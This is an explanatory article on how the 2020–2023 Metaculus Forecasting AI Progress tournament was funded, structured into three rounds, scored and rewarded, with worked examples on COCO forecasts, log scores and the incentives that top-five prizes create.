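# The Metaculus Forecasting AI Progress Tournament (2020–2023): How It Was Designed

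## The tournament, its funder and its parallel run on Hypermind

The website Metaculus opened Forecasting AI Progress, a tournament with $50,000 in prizes, in December 2020. Participants gave probability distributions for measurable signs of progress in artificial intelligence, such as the best published score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or the number of research papers in a subfield. Most questions were about outcomes six months, one year or two years ahead, and some were about later outcomes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. It also paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, to put questions from the same project to a second group of forecasters in early 2021.

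Metaculus gives the start date as 9 December 2020 on the tournament's home page, *Forecasting AI Progress*, but as 14 December in the official rules. It gives the end date as 1 May 2023 on the home page and approximately June 2021 in the rules. Metaculus does not explain the difference, but both end dates make sense if forecasting was to finish in mid-2021 and the two-year questions had their answers by the spring of 2023. Metaculus counts 90 questions, whereas Prieto (2023) counts 111 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of forecast accuracy that Open Philanthropy published.

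### How a question works on Metaculus

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus. On a binary (yes-or-no) question, users enter a probability. On a continuous question, where the answer is a number, they enter a probability distribution over a range set in advance by Metaculus, drawn as a curve that is higher where they think the answer is more likely. Users stake no money. They earn points for accuracy, and in this tournament the points decided who won the forecasting prizes.

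For example, in the year before the tournament, Metaculus user Tamay (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear during 2019 on arXiv, an online repository for research papers. A forecaster who expected about 28,000 but was fairly unsure might draw a curve centred there, with half of its area between 26,000 and 30,000 and thin tails on both sides. The curve is centred on her best guess, and it would be narrower if she were more confident. A colleague with the same best guess but much more certainty might draw a tall, narrow spike, with nearly all his probability between 27,800 and 28,200. The answer turned out to be 27,050. He would score far worse than she would, because he gave the region around that number almost no probability, while she gave it a good share.

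Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, which it shows on the question page. Tamay's question had 42 forecasters, and their community prediction was 27,400, a little over 1% too high. Metaculus also uses a proprietary method to compute a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction. Prieto used the Metaculus prediction to judge the tournament, and he took it when each question closed unless he says otherwise.

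A question closes when Metaculus stops accepting forecasts and resolves when Metaculus settles the answer, which can be months later. Tamay's question opened on 12 August 2019, closed on 31 October and resolved on 3 March 2021, fourteen months after the end of the year it concerned. This delay matters for any claim about how well people forecast far ahead. Prieto measures a forecast's horizon from close to resolution, which gives Tamay's question a horizon of sixteen months, even though only the papers from November and December 2019 had yet to appear when it closed.

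### The 2019 commission

Open Philanthropy recommended paying Metaculus $100,000 for work on forecasts about machine learning. It placed the contract under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, one of several focus areas that also include global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. The recommendation came from Carl Shulman, an external investigator, meaning someone who is not a full-time member of staff. Open Philanthropy discusses external investigators' recommendations with its own decision-makers and bars them from recommending money for organizations with which they have ties. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the awards Open Philanthropy recommends, dates this one to July 2019 in *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*.

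The contract is almost certainly the commission that Prieto describes, since the year, parties and subject all match. The $50,000 in prizes probably came from Open Philanthropy, but it is unclear whether this contract paid for them. The contract's title includes the words "AI Forecasting Tournament", its amount would have covered the prizes twice over, and *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, written by a participant, calls the contest the "OpenPhil / Metaculus" tournament. However, no page from the funder or Metaculus connects the two sums, and Metaculus names no funder on the tournament's home page. Open Philanthropy typically publishes no pages for contractor agreements and made an exception here, so it could have made a further payment without a public record.

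Metaculus ran other AI questions during the seventeen months between the award and the tournament. According to Prieto, it posted a series of them on a subdomain, not on the main site, in late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety specialists. By the time of his analysis, 23 binary and 11 continuous questions had resolved. This smaller, more select group scored better on the continuous questions than the tournament's crowd later did. None of the sources establishes that the $100,000 contract paid for the series, though the timing would fit.

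Metaculus was already experimenting with AI forecasting on a subdomain before the contract. In January 2019, *The AI Fermi Prize* (jacobklagerros, 2019) announced prizes of $400 and $200 for the two best commenters in each of four short rounds, which ended that March. The subdomain may well be the one that later carried the series Prieto describes, but neither he nor the announcement confirms this. The Metaculus AI team chose the winners at its own discretion, rewarding people who explained their predictions or built models that others could use. Nearly all of the tournament's money, by contrast, went to forecasters for accuracy, with a small share set aside for essays.

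The $100,000 is small compared with what Open Philanthropy later gave Metaculus. Open Philanthropy lists awards of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million for developing the platform, and $532,400 for forecasting tournaments. The most detailed account of how the tournament's forecasts fared therefore comes from a major funder of Metaculus, and Prieto warns that nobody else had thoroughly vetted his results. However, he found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, which suggests that he wasn't trying to make it look good.

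### What the organizers wanted

Metaculus said on the tournament's home page that it wanted to collect a very large dataset of forecasts about AI over a range of time spans, train models to combine those forecasts as well as possible, and use both to build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". It promised to make the results public. It also recruited an advisory board of six: Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Carroll Wainwright of OpenAI, Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index. Wainwright also co-founded Metaculus.

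To be eligible for a prize, participants had to answer every question, including those that would resolve after the prizes had gone out and so could not affect the ranking. In a notice of 15 December 2020, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the organizers said they wanted to measure how accuracy changes with the time span of a forecast. If participants could choose their questions, cautious people might answer mostly short-range questions and leave the long-range ones to bolder people. A difference in accuracy between short and long horizons could then be due to who answered. Having the same people answer everything removes much of that problem. The organizers also intended to train their own systems on the long-range forecasts.

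A model trained to combine forecasts can learn how much weight to give each forecaster, and how far to correct them, only from questions that have resolved. By June 2023, Prieto reports, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved, not counting any with ambiguous answers. The organizers called the dataset "massive", and with 25 to 100 forecasters on each question it did hold thousands of forecasts to learn from, but these concerned only 69 outcomes. Some of those outcomes were probably not independent, since one strong new system can raise the record on several benchmarks at once.

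The organizers did not define how complete or precise the map had to be. Distributions for benchmark scores, paper counts and share prices give it some reference points, but someone still has to judge what they mean for AI as a whole. The essay prize invited participants to attempt that judgment.

### The second crowd

Hypermind says it has worked in France and the United States since 2000. Emile Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick founded the company, which builds prediction markets for clients and keeps a panel of several hundred selected forecasters. According to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, Hypermind's contest ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021. Entry was free, the best forecasters shared about $7,000, and Hypermind's algorithms were to combine the entries into collective predictions.

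The Hypermind contest had 26 questions, roughly a quarter as many as Metaculus had, on four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Prieto sorts the Metaculus questions into essentially the same four. He writes that the questions ran in parallel on Hypermind, which sounds as though all of them did, but the count of 26 suggests that only some did, unless Hypermind ran the others separately.

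Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind to work with Metaculus on an AI forecasting tournament. Luke Muehlhauser was the investigator. Good Ventures's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the award to March 2021, when the contest had already been open for at least two weeks. The arrangement was probably older, because ActuIA named Open Philanthropy as the funder when it announced the contest, and the Metaculus rules that give December 2020 as the tournament's start mention Hypermind. If the $7,000 in prizes came out of the contract, they made up about 6% of it. Open Philanthropy does not break down the rest.

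A second crowd can help explain a bad forecast. Suppose Metaculus users had expected far too little progress on a benchmark. If Hypermind's forecasters had made the same mistake, the likely explanation would be a real surprise or a misleading question. If Hypermind's forecasters had come close to the answer, that would suggest a problem with the Metaculus crowd or the way Metaculus combined its forecasts. The comparison could not show much more than that, because the platforms differed in their forecasters, prize money, tools for drawing a distribution and aggregation methods all at once.

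Metaculus barred its participants from forecasting on any other platform with the same questions, naming Hypermind as an example. The ban kept one person from influencing both platforms' aggregate forecasts or collecting two prizes for the same research. It could not stop information from passing between the platforms, since a Hypermind forecaster was presumably free to look up the Metaculus community prediction before forecasting.

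There appears to be no published comparison of the two crowds on the tournament's own questions, and Prieto explicitly excluded the Hypermind forecasts from his analysis. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) offers the nearest substitute, a comparison of the crowds' forecasts on two other benchmarks. The forecasts were of the best accuracy any AI system would reach by 30 June 2023 on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, took the Metaculus forecasts from 17 July 2022 and the Hypermind forecasts from 14 August, so Hypermind's crowd had four more weeks of news.

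Metaculus still came out ahead overall. On MMLU, the result fell far outside Hypermind's distribution. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind did better because its distribution was narrower and still contained the answer. A year earlier, the results on both benchmarks had fallen far outside what Hypermind's forecasters expected. Two benchmarks are weak evidence about which platform's forecasters are better, and Hypermind's software may partly explain its misses. A Hypermind participant, commenting on Steinhardt's article, recalled that an earlier version of the site had capped the width of the distributions people could enter. Such a cap would make uncertain forecasters look overconfident. Anyone comparing the platforms on the tournament's questions would first have to find out whether the same cap applied in early 2021.

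Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records a separate contract with Hypermind for $147,180, also from March 2021, which is easy to confuse with the tournament's funding. It gives the purpose only as support for forecasts on AI development and names no contest. The contract may have funded Steinhardt's project, but at least two Hypermind efforts from that year fit the description. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog Bounded Regret, Steinhardt wrote that his research group had commissioned six questions earlier that year, and he linked to Hypermind's site. The March 2021 *Forecasting Newsletter* mentions a Hypermind tournament on the state of AI in 2030, with $3,000 in rewards.

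The $147,180 contract more likely paid for Steinhardt's questions. They asked for forecasts at four yearly dates up to 2025, and a contest that appears to continue them, Arising Intelligence 2022, drew 146 forecasters, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. A project of that length fits the sum better than a single contest with $3,000 in prizes. However, Open Philanthropy's description of the contract would fit either, and nothing in it points to the Metaculus tournament. Excluding that contract, the documented funding for the tournament and its parallel run is $221,124.

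## The three rounds and their forecast horizons

Metaculus divided the tournament into three rounds of about 30 questions and gave participants two months to forecast in each. Most questions in a round were about the same date, which was 6, 12 or 24 months after the round opened. Metaculus named the rounds after terms from statistics and machine learning, but the names are unrelated to the questions. The Deep Learning round, for example, was the one with the 24-month horizon.

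| Round | Open for forecasts | Main date asked about | Opening to that date | Close to that date | Questions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | mid-December 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 6 months | 4 months | 29 |
| Hill Climbing | mid-January to mid-March 2021 | 14 January 2022 | 12 months | 10 months | 29 |
| Deep Learning | mid-February to mid-April 2021 | 14 February 2023 | 24 months | 22 months | 30 |

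The question counts come from Metaculus' *Contests*, a page of old leaderboards. Some questions used other dates because the figures to be forecast come out on a fixed schedule. The TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest publicly known supercomputers, comes out every June and November, so Metaculus asked about its June 2021, November 2021 and November 2022 lists.

The rounds overlapped, with two open at any time from mid-January to mid-March 2021. Anyone who entered all three had about 90 questions to answer in four months.

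Metaculus gives conflicting start dates for the Deep Learning round. Its FAQ lists the round as running from mid-January to mid-April 2021, a three-month span that would break the two-month rule. The leaderboard lists it as running from 13 February to 16 April, and the round's two-year questions opened on 14 February. The February start is almost certainly right, and the January date probably repeats the one for Hill Climbing on the line above.

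Metaculus's page for the Deep Learning questions also gives 14 January as the start, probably for a different reason. Metaculus now groups some questions that ask about the same quantity at different dates. The group on the computation used to train AI systems opened on 14 January 2021 and contains both Hill Climbing and Deep Learning questions. If the page takes its start date from its oldest entry, this group would make the Deep Learning round appear to start a month too early.

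Metaculus describes the Hill Climbing round on its leaderboard as covering "timeframes of 6-months and longer", but the rules give 12 months. The same wording appears on the Maximum Likelihood leaderboard, so it was probably copied from one to the other. The Hill Climbing questions opened in January 2021 and asked about January 2022, which matches the rules.

### One benchmark at three horizons

Metaculus asked about many indicators in more than one round, including the best published result on COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers use to test object detection. A system has to name the objects in each photograph and draw a box around each one. Its score, called box average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the system finds more of the objects, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more accurately.

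Metaculus opened the first COCO question in December 2020, with a target date of 14 June 2021. The target dates in the next two rounds were 14 January 2022 and 14 February 2023. The table compares the Metaculus prediction when each question closed with the outcome. The percentile is the share of the forecast distribution below the true answer, so 50 would mean the median was exactly right.

| Date asked about | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus median | Percentile of the outcome |
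|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 57.36 | 57.32 to 57.61 | 58.70 | +1.34 | 97 |
| 14 January 2022 | 58.86 | 57.59 to 62.07 | 63.30 | +4.44 | 93 |
| 14 February 2023 | 63.49 | 60.93 to 66.20 | 65.40 | +1.91 | 78 |

All three medians were too low. The median for June 2021 came closest, but that forecast was the worst of the three as a probability distribution, because the crowd had put half of its probability into a band only 0.29 points wide. Forecasters expected the record to barely change, and a new paper beat it about a month after the question closed. The median for February 2023 missed by more, but the middle half of the forecast's probability covered a range of 5.27 points that contained the answer. The one-year forecast had by far the largest error.

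The simpler community prediction had medians of 57.5, 59.3 and 62.8. It ranks the first and last dates the same way in points and has the same large miss on the middle date, so the pattern doesn't depend on Metaculus's proprietary method.

These three questions can't show whether people forecast COCO better two years ahead than six months ahead, because the forecasters looking further ahead also had newer information. The paper that surprised the first group of forecasters appeared around the middle of March 2021, just as the Hill Climbing question closed. Forecasters in the Deep Learning round had about another month to notice it and raise their estimates. If Metaculus had opened all three questions on the same day, the forecasters would at least have had the same news.

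### What repetition gains and costs

Repeating an indicator at different horizons makes it easier to compare accuracy across them. If the six-month questions had all been about share prices and the two-year questions all about benchmarks, it would have been impossible to tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the horizon or the subject. The COCO questions use the same subject and unit for different dates.

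The wording of the questions sometimes changed between forecast dates. For several benchmarks, including Cityscapes (labelling every part of a street scene) and miniImageNet (recognizing a kind of object from one example), the two-year questions are limited in their titles to models "not trained on extra data", a restriction missing from the titles for earlier dates. It may already have been in the fine print of the earlier questions, but anyone comparing the forecasts would need to check, since it can change which system holds the record.

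A bigger problem is that the questions are not independent. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions, 24 from the first round, 22 from the second and 23 from the third. They cover only about 30 indicators, 14 of which appear at all three horizons, so the 69 outcomes provide much less information than 69 unrelated ones would.

SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, is an extreme case. The best score was 90.94 in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. Nobody beat the record between those dates, so Metaculus in effect scored its forecasters three times on the same fact. More generally, a benchmark record can only rise, so a surprisingly good system that appears early raises the answer to every later question. Forecasters can allow for it only if they see it before those questions close.

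The Hill Climbing questions about research papers counted those published from 14 January 2021 to 14 January 2022, and the Deep Learning ones counted those published from 14 February 2021 to 14 February 2023. The two periods share eleven months. If researchers published fewer papers than expected in 2021, both forecasts would be too high.

The natural way to use the repetition is to compare the forecasts for each indicator, then check whether they differ in the same direction across indicators. Prieto found that accuracy didn't change with horizon, but his regression controlled only for a question's broad category (benchmarks, computing and so on) rather than the specific indicator, so it made little use of the repetition.

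He also blurs the differences between the rounds by measuring horizon from a question's close to its resolution. The COCO question for January 2022 closed on 13 March 2021 and resolved on 22 March 2022, so it counts as more than a year, although forecasters were looking only ten months ahead. Metaculus took even longer to resolve a question about an index of object-detection results for June 2021. It closed on 13 February 2021 and resolved on 22 November, so a four-month forecast counts as more than nine months. It would be more sensible to measure from the day a question closed to the date named in it.

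### Forecasts fixed 22 months ahead

The Deep Learning questions about February 2023 closed in mid-April 2021, so participants could not change their forecasts during the last 22 months. This kept the forecast horizon long and nearly the same for everyone. If Metaculus had left the questions open, a participant could have waited until January 2023, looked up the current record and entered a narrow distribution around it. The final crowd forecast would then have been a poor measure of how well participants could forecast two years ahead.

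The drawback was that forecasters could not revise their forecasts after April 2021, even if they realized that summer that progress on COCO was faster than expected. The forecasts also predate all of 2022, including the fall in technology shares that upset some of the economic questions. They show what Metaculus users believed in April 2021, not what they believed shortly before the questions resolved. They also can't show how quickly forecasters respond to news, which matters to a funder that expects to consult forecasts repeatedly.

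### The questions that did not count

Every round also had compulsory but unscored questions that would resolve after the prizes were distributed, which the tournament called out-of-sample questions. Metaculus told participants that these "might be the most important to answer" for understanding the future of AI.

The exact cutoff is less clear. In its FAQ, Metaculus said that nothing beyond about mid-February 2022 would count and implied that it would pay all the prizes by 2022. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly all of the Deep Learning round, which had its own $7,500 in prizes and consisted mostly of questions about February 2023. The year is probably a mistake, because Metaculus was replying to someone who asked about questions reaching more than two years ahead, and two years after the last round opened is February 2023.

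The leaderboard supports this reading. Most of the leading players in the Deep Learning round have credit for 26 of the 30 questions, which would be impossible if the two-year questions had not counted. The four questions they lack, and the five of 29 that the Hill Climbing leaders lack, are probably mostly out-of-sample questions.

The incentives worked against the organizers' priorities. To stay eligible, participants had to enter one forecast, of any quality, on each out-of-sample question. They could improve their ranking by working on forecasts of June 2021 benchmarks, but not by working on forecasts of 2030 supercomputers. Someone who cared only about the money would have drawn a rough curve for each out-of-sample question and put no more work into it.

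Metaculus offered other reasons to take care on these questions. It promised to keep tracking everyone's accuracy on them, and it said the forecasts would feature in the analyses for its essay prize. Many of its users also forecast without any prize, for their track record or out of interest. These motives may have been enough for some participants, but they also applied to the scored questions, which offered cash as well.

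The number of forecasters is not conclusive evidence of how seriously people took the task. For the image-classification index, which combines results on several benchmarks, the June 2021 question had 61 forecasters and the December 2026 question had 79. But the later question stayed open for four more years, so its total includes people who were not part of the tournament.

Making the questions compulsory was still better than making them optional, since many participants would otherwise have skipped them. But the rule couldn't ensure that participants put equal effort into every forecast, which was a problem because the tournament was supposed to compare accuracy across horizons. If the six-year forecasts turn out worse than the two-year ones, the longer horizon may be to blame, or people may have worked less hard on them. Metaculus could have reduced this problem by holding back part of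 the prize money until the end of 2026. Winners would have had to wait almost six years for it, which would have weakened the incentive but not removed it.

### Which long-range questions are still open

Few of the long-range questions had come due by early October 2026. A large batch falls due in December 2026 or on 1 January 2027:

- Metaculus asked for the values of the image-classification index and a similar index for object detection on 14 December 2026. The latest medians are 204 and 188.
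- It asked for the best accuracy on miniImageNet on the same date, with a median of 91%.
- On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Metaculus asked about both December 2024 and December 2026. The earlier date has passed, though it is unclear whether Metaculus has settled the answer.
- It asked how many papers on AI safety, interpretability or explainability would appear on arXiv from 2021 through 2026. The latest estimate is 7,121, and the question was still unresolved in June 2026.
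- Two more questions count papers up to the start of 2027, one on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) and one on few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples).

Other questions run to 2030 or 2031. Metaculus asked how fast the top supercomputer on the June 2030 list would be. The median forecast is 49.9 exaFLOPS, or about 50 billion billion operations a second, with half of the probability between 20 and 114. The group of questions on training computation runs to the end of 2030, and its open question has a median of 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations a second, so the median is about 6 × 10^27 operations. The count of AI safety papers has a second version that runs until February 2031, as does a count of papers on multi-modal learning, in which systems combine kinds of data such as text and images.

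These medians can include revisions made for about four years after the rounds ended, because Metaculus kept most of the questions open until some time between February and April 2025. They are therefore not six-year or ten-year forecasts from the tournament. The image-classification question closed on 13 February 2025, 22 months before its answer was due, which is the same horizon as in the Deep Learning round.

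Prieto judged the scored questions by the forecast at close. Applying his method to the December 2026 batch would produce another set of forecasts made roughly two years ahead. To test the long horizon that the organizers cared about, an analyst would have to look up each question's forecast from early 2021, when the scored questions in the same round closed. Those are also the only forecasts in the batch that participants had to make to win a prize.

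### Why the question counts differ

The sources give at least five totals for the number of questions in the tournament. Metaculus lists 81 for the prize that covered all three rounds, while its leaderboards for the separate rounds list 29, 29 and 30, or 88 in all. The tournament's home page gives 90, and Prieto gives 111. Metaculus's collections of questions for each round contain 51, 34 and 31, or 116 in all.

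Different ways of counting grouped questions could explain much of the gap between 90 and 111. For example, the group on the combined speed of the TOP500 machines covers five dates, so it could count as one question or five. Prieto's 69 resolved questions include three from that group, so he evidently counted each date separately. Five or six groups of that size would account for the difference, although Metaculus doesn't say how it arrived at 90.

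Cancelled questions also affect the question count. On 15 January 2021 Metaculus opened a second COCO question for January 2022 that asked for "average precision" without specifying boxes. COCO also has an average precision for object outlines, so the wording allowed two answers. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on the day it closed, with 25 forecasters and a median of 56.1, about three points below the median on the box question. Under the rules, participants no longer had to answer an ambiguous question to qualify for a prize, so this one belongs in a count of all the questions Metaculus posted but not in a count of those prizewinners had to answer.

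The total of 81 may leave out such cases, but Metaculus doesn't explain it. The Maximum Likelihood round is even harder to reconcile, because Metaculus lists 29 questions for it but credits some players with 45. The figure of 111 is the right comparison for Prieto's 69 resolved questions, since both come from the same count. About 90 better describes the size of the contest that participants entered.

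## Scoring, prizes and who took part

Metaculus ranked participants by points, which were the main score on its site until late 2023. A forecaster earned points for giving the true answer a high probability, for giving it more probability than other forecasters did, and for doing so early. The prizes went to the people with the most points, provided they had answered every question.

### How Metaculus calculated points

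For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a forecaster's points at any one moment as:

points = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

L is a log score, B is the result of bets against the other forecasters, and N is the number of forecasters on the question.

L is the base-2 logarithm of p/0.5, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero whatever happens. A forecast of 80% scores 0.68 if the event happens and −1.32 if it doesn't. The log score is proper, which means forecasters do best on average by entering what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect 0.28 from entering 80% but only 0.21 from entering 90%, because the extra gain if the event happens is too small to make up for the extra loss if it doesn't.

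B rewards forecasters for beating the community. In an explanation of the old points, Metaculus describes a bet between each pair of forecasters, with the rival's probability setting the odds. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and enters 80%, while a rival enters 40%. She is betting that the event will happen, and before scaling she wins 0.6 if it does and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. Exaggerating doesn't help here either. If she entered 95%, she would also be betting on the event against a rival at 90%, winning 0.1 if it happens and losing 0.9 if it doesn't. Since she believes the event is only 80% likely, she would expect to lose 0.1 on that bet on average.

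The weights depend on the number of forecasters, N, with a(N) = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30) and b(N) = 30 log₂(1 + N/30). With 30 forecasters the weights are 60 and 30, and with 90 they are 75 and 60, so beating other forecasters matters more on popular questions. The sum of two proper scores is also proper, so the total still rewards honest forecasts.

Metaculus's two descriptions of its points system differ on some details, including the exact form of the bet. The FAQ lists only one later change to its formula, the end of a closing bonus in May 2022, so scoring in 2020–2021 probably used the formula above plus that bonus.

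Finally, Metaculus averaged the points over the whole time the question was open, counting zero for any time before a participant's first forecast. If a question was open for 60 days and someone waited 15 days before entering a forecast worth 40 points, she earned 30. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) explained that the aim was to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible. It conceded that a last-minute forecast would now count for very little, and said that a fraction of the score might be based on the final forecast.

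The closing bonus, worth 50%, probably served that purpose. If it depended only on the final forecast, that forecast determined about a third of the points. The ranking therefore mostly reflected how good a participant's forecasts were over the full two months of a round, whereas Prieto judged the crowd by its forecast at close.

### A narrow forecast against a wide one

Metaculus writes out the full formula only for yes-or-no questions, but most of the tournament's questions asked for a number. For those, the log score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer instead of a probability. It compares that height with a flat line across the whole range, which represents knowing nothing.

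Suppose two forecasters are predicting a benchmark score between 0 and 100, and both draw bell curves centred on 60. The first forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 52 and 68. The second's has a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds lies between 58 and 62. A flat line from 0 to 100 has a height of 0.01 per point.

| True answer | Height of her wide curve | Her log score | Height of his narrow curve | His log score |
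|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61, near the median | 0.049 | +2.31 | 0.176 | +4.14 |
| 66, in his tail | 0.038 | +1.91 | 0.002 | −2.17 |

He beats her by 1.83 if the answer is 61, but she beats him by 4.08 if it is 66. Her score is nearly the same in both cases, while his changes by more than 6.

His curve is higher than hers only within about 3.4 points of 60. If her view of the uncertainty is right, the answer will fall in that band, and he will beat her, on about one question in three, even though he is badly overconfident. On average, though, she can expect about +1.6 per question and he about −1.4. His average would be much lower if Metaculus did not add a small uniform component to every forecast, which limits how much anyone can lose.

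A forecaster can even get the worst score when their median is the closest to the answer. In an example from Metaculus (2022), three people forecast a country's GDP, which turns out to be 2.0. The one with a median of 2.4 comes last, behind people with medians of 1.4 and 2.5, because his curve is so narrow that it is close to zero at 2.0.

The tournament's leaderboards show that participants could lose far more points than they could win. In the Hill Climbing round, the best player finished with 714 points and the worst with −2,666, although both had answered every question that counted.

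### How the money was divided

Metaculus offered $43,500 for forecasting and $6,500 for essays. Each round had its own prize, the Bayes Prize rewarded the best results across all three rounds, and the Dreyfus Prize was for essays. Five people could win money from each prize.

| Place | Maximum Likelihood | Hill Climbing | Deep Learning | Bayes (all rounds) | Dreyfus (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
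| 1st | $2,200 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,250 |
| 2nd | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 | $1,750 |
| 3rd | $1,300 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $3,500 | $1,250 |
| 4th | $1,100 | $1,250 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $750 |
| 5th | $900 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $7,000 | $9,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $6,500 |
| Share of $50,000 | 14% | 18% | 15% | 40% | 13% |

The Bayes Prize was 40% of the prize money, which gave people a good reason to stay for all three rounds. Another 15% was reserved for the Deep Learning round, which had two-year questions. Those questions also counted towards the Bayes Prize, making up 26 of the 75 questions on the overall leaderboard. If the Bayes money is divided equally among those 75 questions, the two-year questions account for about $14,400 of the tournament's prize money, or 29%.

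Each of these prizes went only to the top five. The participant who came fifth overall stood to win $1,500, while the one who came sixth would get nothing from the Bayes Prize, however close their scores.

### What participants had to do

The rule about answering every question applied to each round separately, but the Bayes Prize required a forecast on every question in the tournament. Each person could use only one account and had to prove their identity before collecting any money.

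The rule about accounts protects the relative part of the score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how someone could enter bad forecasts from many puppet accounts to make their real account look good by comparison. This would also make the crowd's forecast worse.

Requiring an answer to every question also dealt with a common complaint about Metaculus points, that they rewarded quantity over effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discussed this complaint in March 2021. On many questions a forecaster gained points even if she was completely wrong, so someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Metaculus later acknowledged that the old points rewarded predicting many questions. In the tournament, however, everyone eligible for a given prize had answered the same questions,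 so nobody could win it just by answering more questions.

For the Hill Climbing and Deep Learning prizes, participants also had to post at least three comments on the round's questions before the round closed. Sempere and Lawsen write that the organizers added this rule because the first round had drawn very few forecasts. They may have meant few comments, since requiring comments was unlikely to attract more forecasters.

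Competitors have a reason to keep quiet, because if a participant mentions in a comment that a new paper is about to break a record, her rivals can raise their forecasts too. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she now commented less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realizing that sharing information wasn't in a forecaster's interest. Sempere and Lawsen also found that the top ten commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast on, with a median of 9%. Three comments on about 30 questions is 10%, so the rule required little more than a typical top forecaster wrote anyway. It also set no standard for the content of the comments, so a participant could comply without sharing anything useful.

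### How many people could win

Few participants answered every question. Of the 94 players on Metaculus's Hill Climbing leaderboard, 40 answered only one question and 20 answered all 24 that counted. In the Deep Learning round, 25 of the 76 listed players answered all 26 questions. For the Bayes Prize, Metaculus shows only the top 100 players. Of these, 15 answered all 75 questions, and a few lower-ranked players may have done so too.

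Even these figures may overstate how many people were eligible, because the leaderboards don't show who answered the unscored questions or posted the three comments.

Meeting all the conditions was a large part of winning a prize. Each contest had five prizes, so ignoring skill, someone who met the conditions had roughly a one-in-four chance of winning something in Hill Climbing and one in five in Deep Learning. For the Bayes Prize, the chance may have been as high as one in three. Hill Climbing had even fewer serious competitors than these odds suggest, since six of the 20 people who completed it finished with negative points.

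Under a strict reading of the rules, a single unanswered question could cost a player prize money. The player with the third-highest score in Hill Climbing answered 23 of the 24 questions and would have lost $1,750. The player who came fifth overall answered 74 of the 75 and would have lost $1,500. Ten people in Hill Climbing missed exactly one question, which suggests that one of the questions was easy to overlook. The leaderboards don't show whether Metaculus made exceptions.

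The same few people also competed for several prizes. The user PepeS came first overall, first in Hill Climbing and fourth in Deep Learning. If Metaculus paid according to those rankings, PepeS won at least $11,550, more than a quarter of the prize money for forecasting.

Final rank was only a rough guide to skill. Seventeen people answered every counted question in both the Hill Climbing and Deep Learning rounds. The rank correlation between their results in the two rounds is about 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order both times and 0 no relationship. One of them, feistyguar, went from 90th place to 9th. The rounds shared many indicators, which should have made the results more alike. With only 17 people, the correlation is a rough estimate, but luck evidently had a lot to do with who finished in the top five.

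The small number of finishers also affects the research, because the organizers wanted the same forecasters at every horizon and got about 15. The rest of the crowd changed between rounds, and even between questions. An analyst with the individual forecasts could compare horizons using only those 15 people, but none of the published accuracy figures are limited to them.

Turnout in the first round is harder to establish. The Maximum Likelihood leaderboard from Metaculus has inconsistent question counts, and its names don't fit the overall leaderboard. A user called Pazzaz has 1,192 points from 25 questions on the overall leaderboard but isn't on the Hill Climbing or Deep Learning lists. Those points must have come from the first round, where they would have been among the best scores, yet Pazzaz isn't in the top 100 on that round's leaderboard. That page probably shows results for a different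 set of questions, so it can't be relied on to show who won the Maximum Likelihood Prize.

### Why top-five prizes can reward risk

Metaculus told participants to expect the highest score if they reported their true beliefs. This was good advice for earning points, but the prizes depended on rank. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters competing for one prize. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens. This lowers her expected score but raises her estimated chance of winning the prize from 20% to 80%.

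People do use this kind of strategy. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner without using chance. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do at least as well as the honest one.

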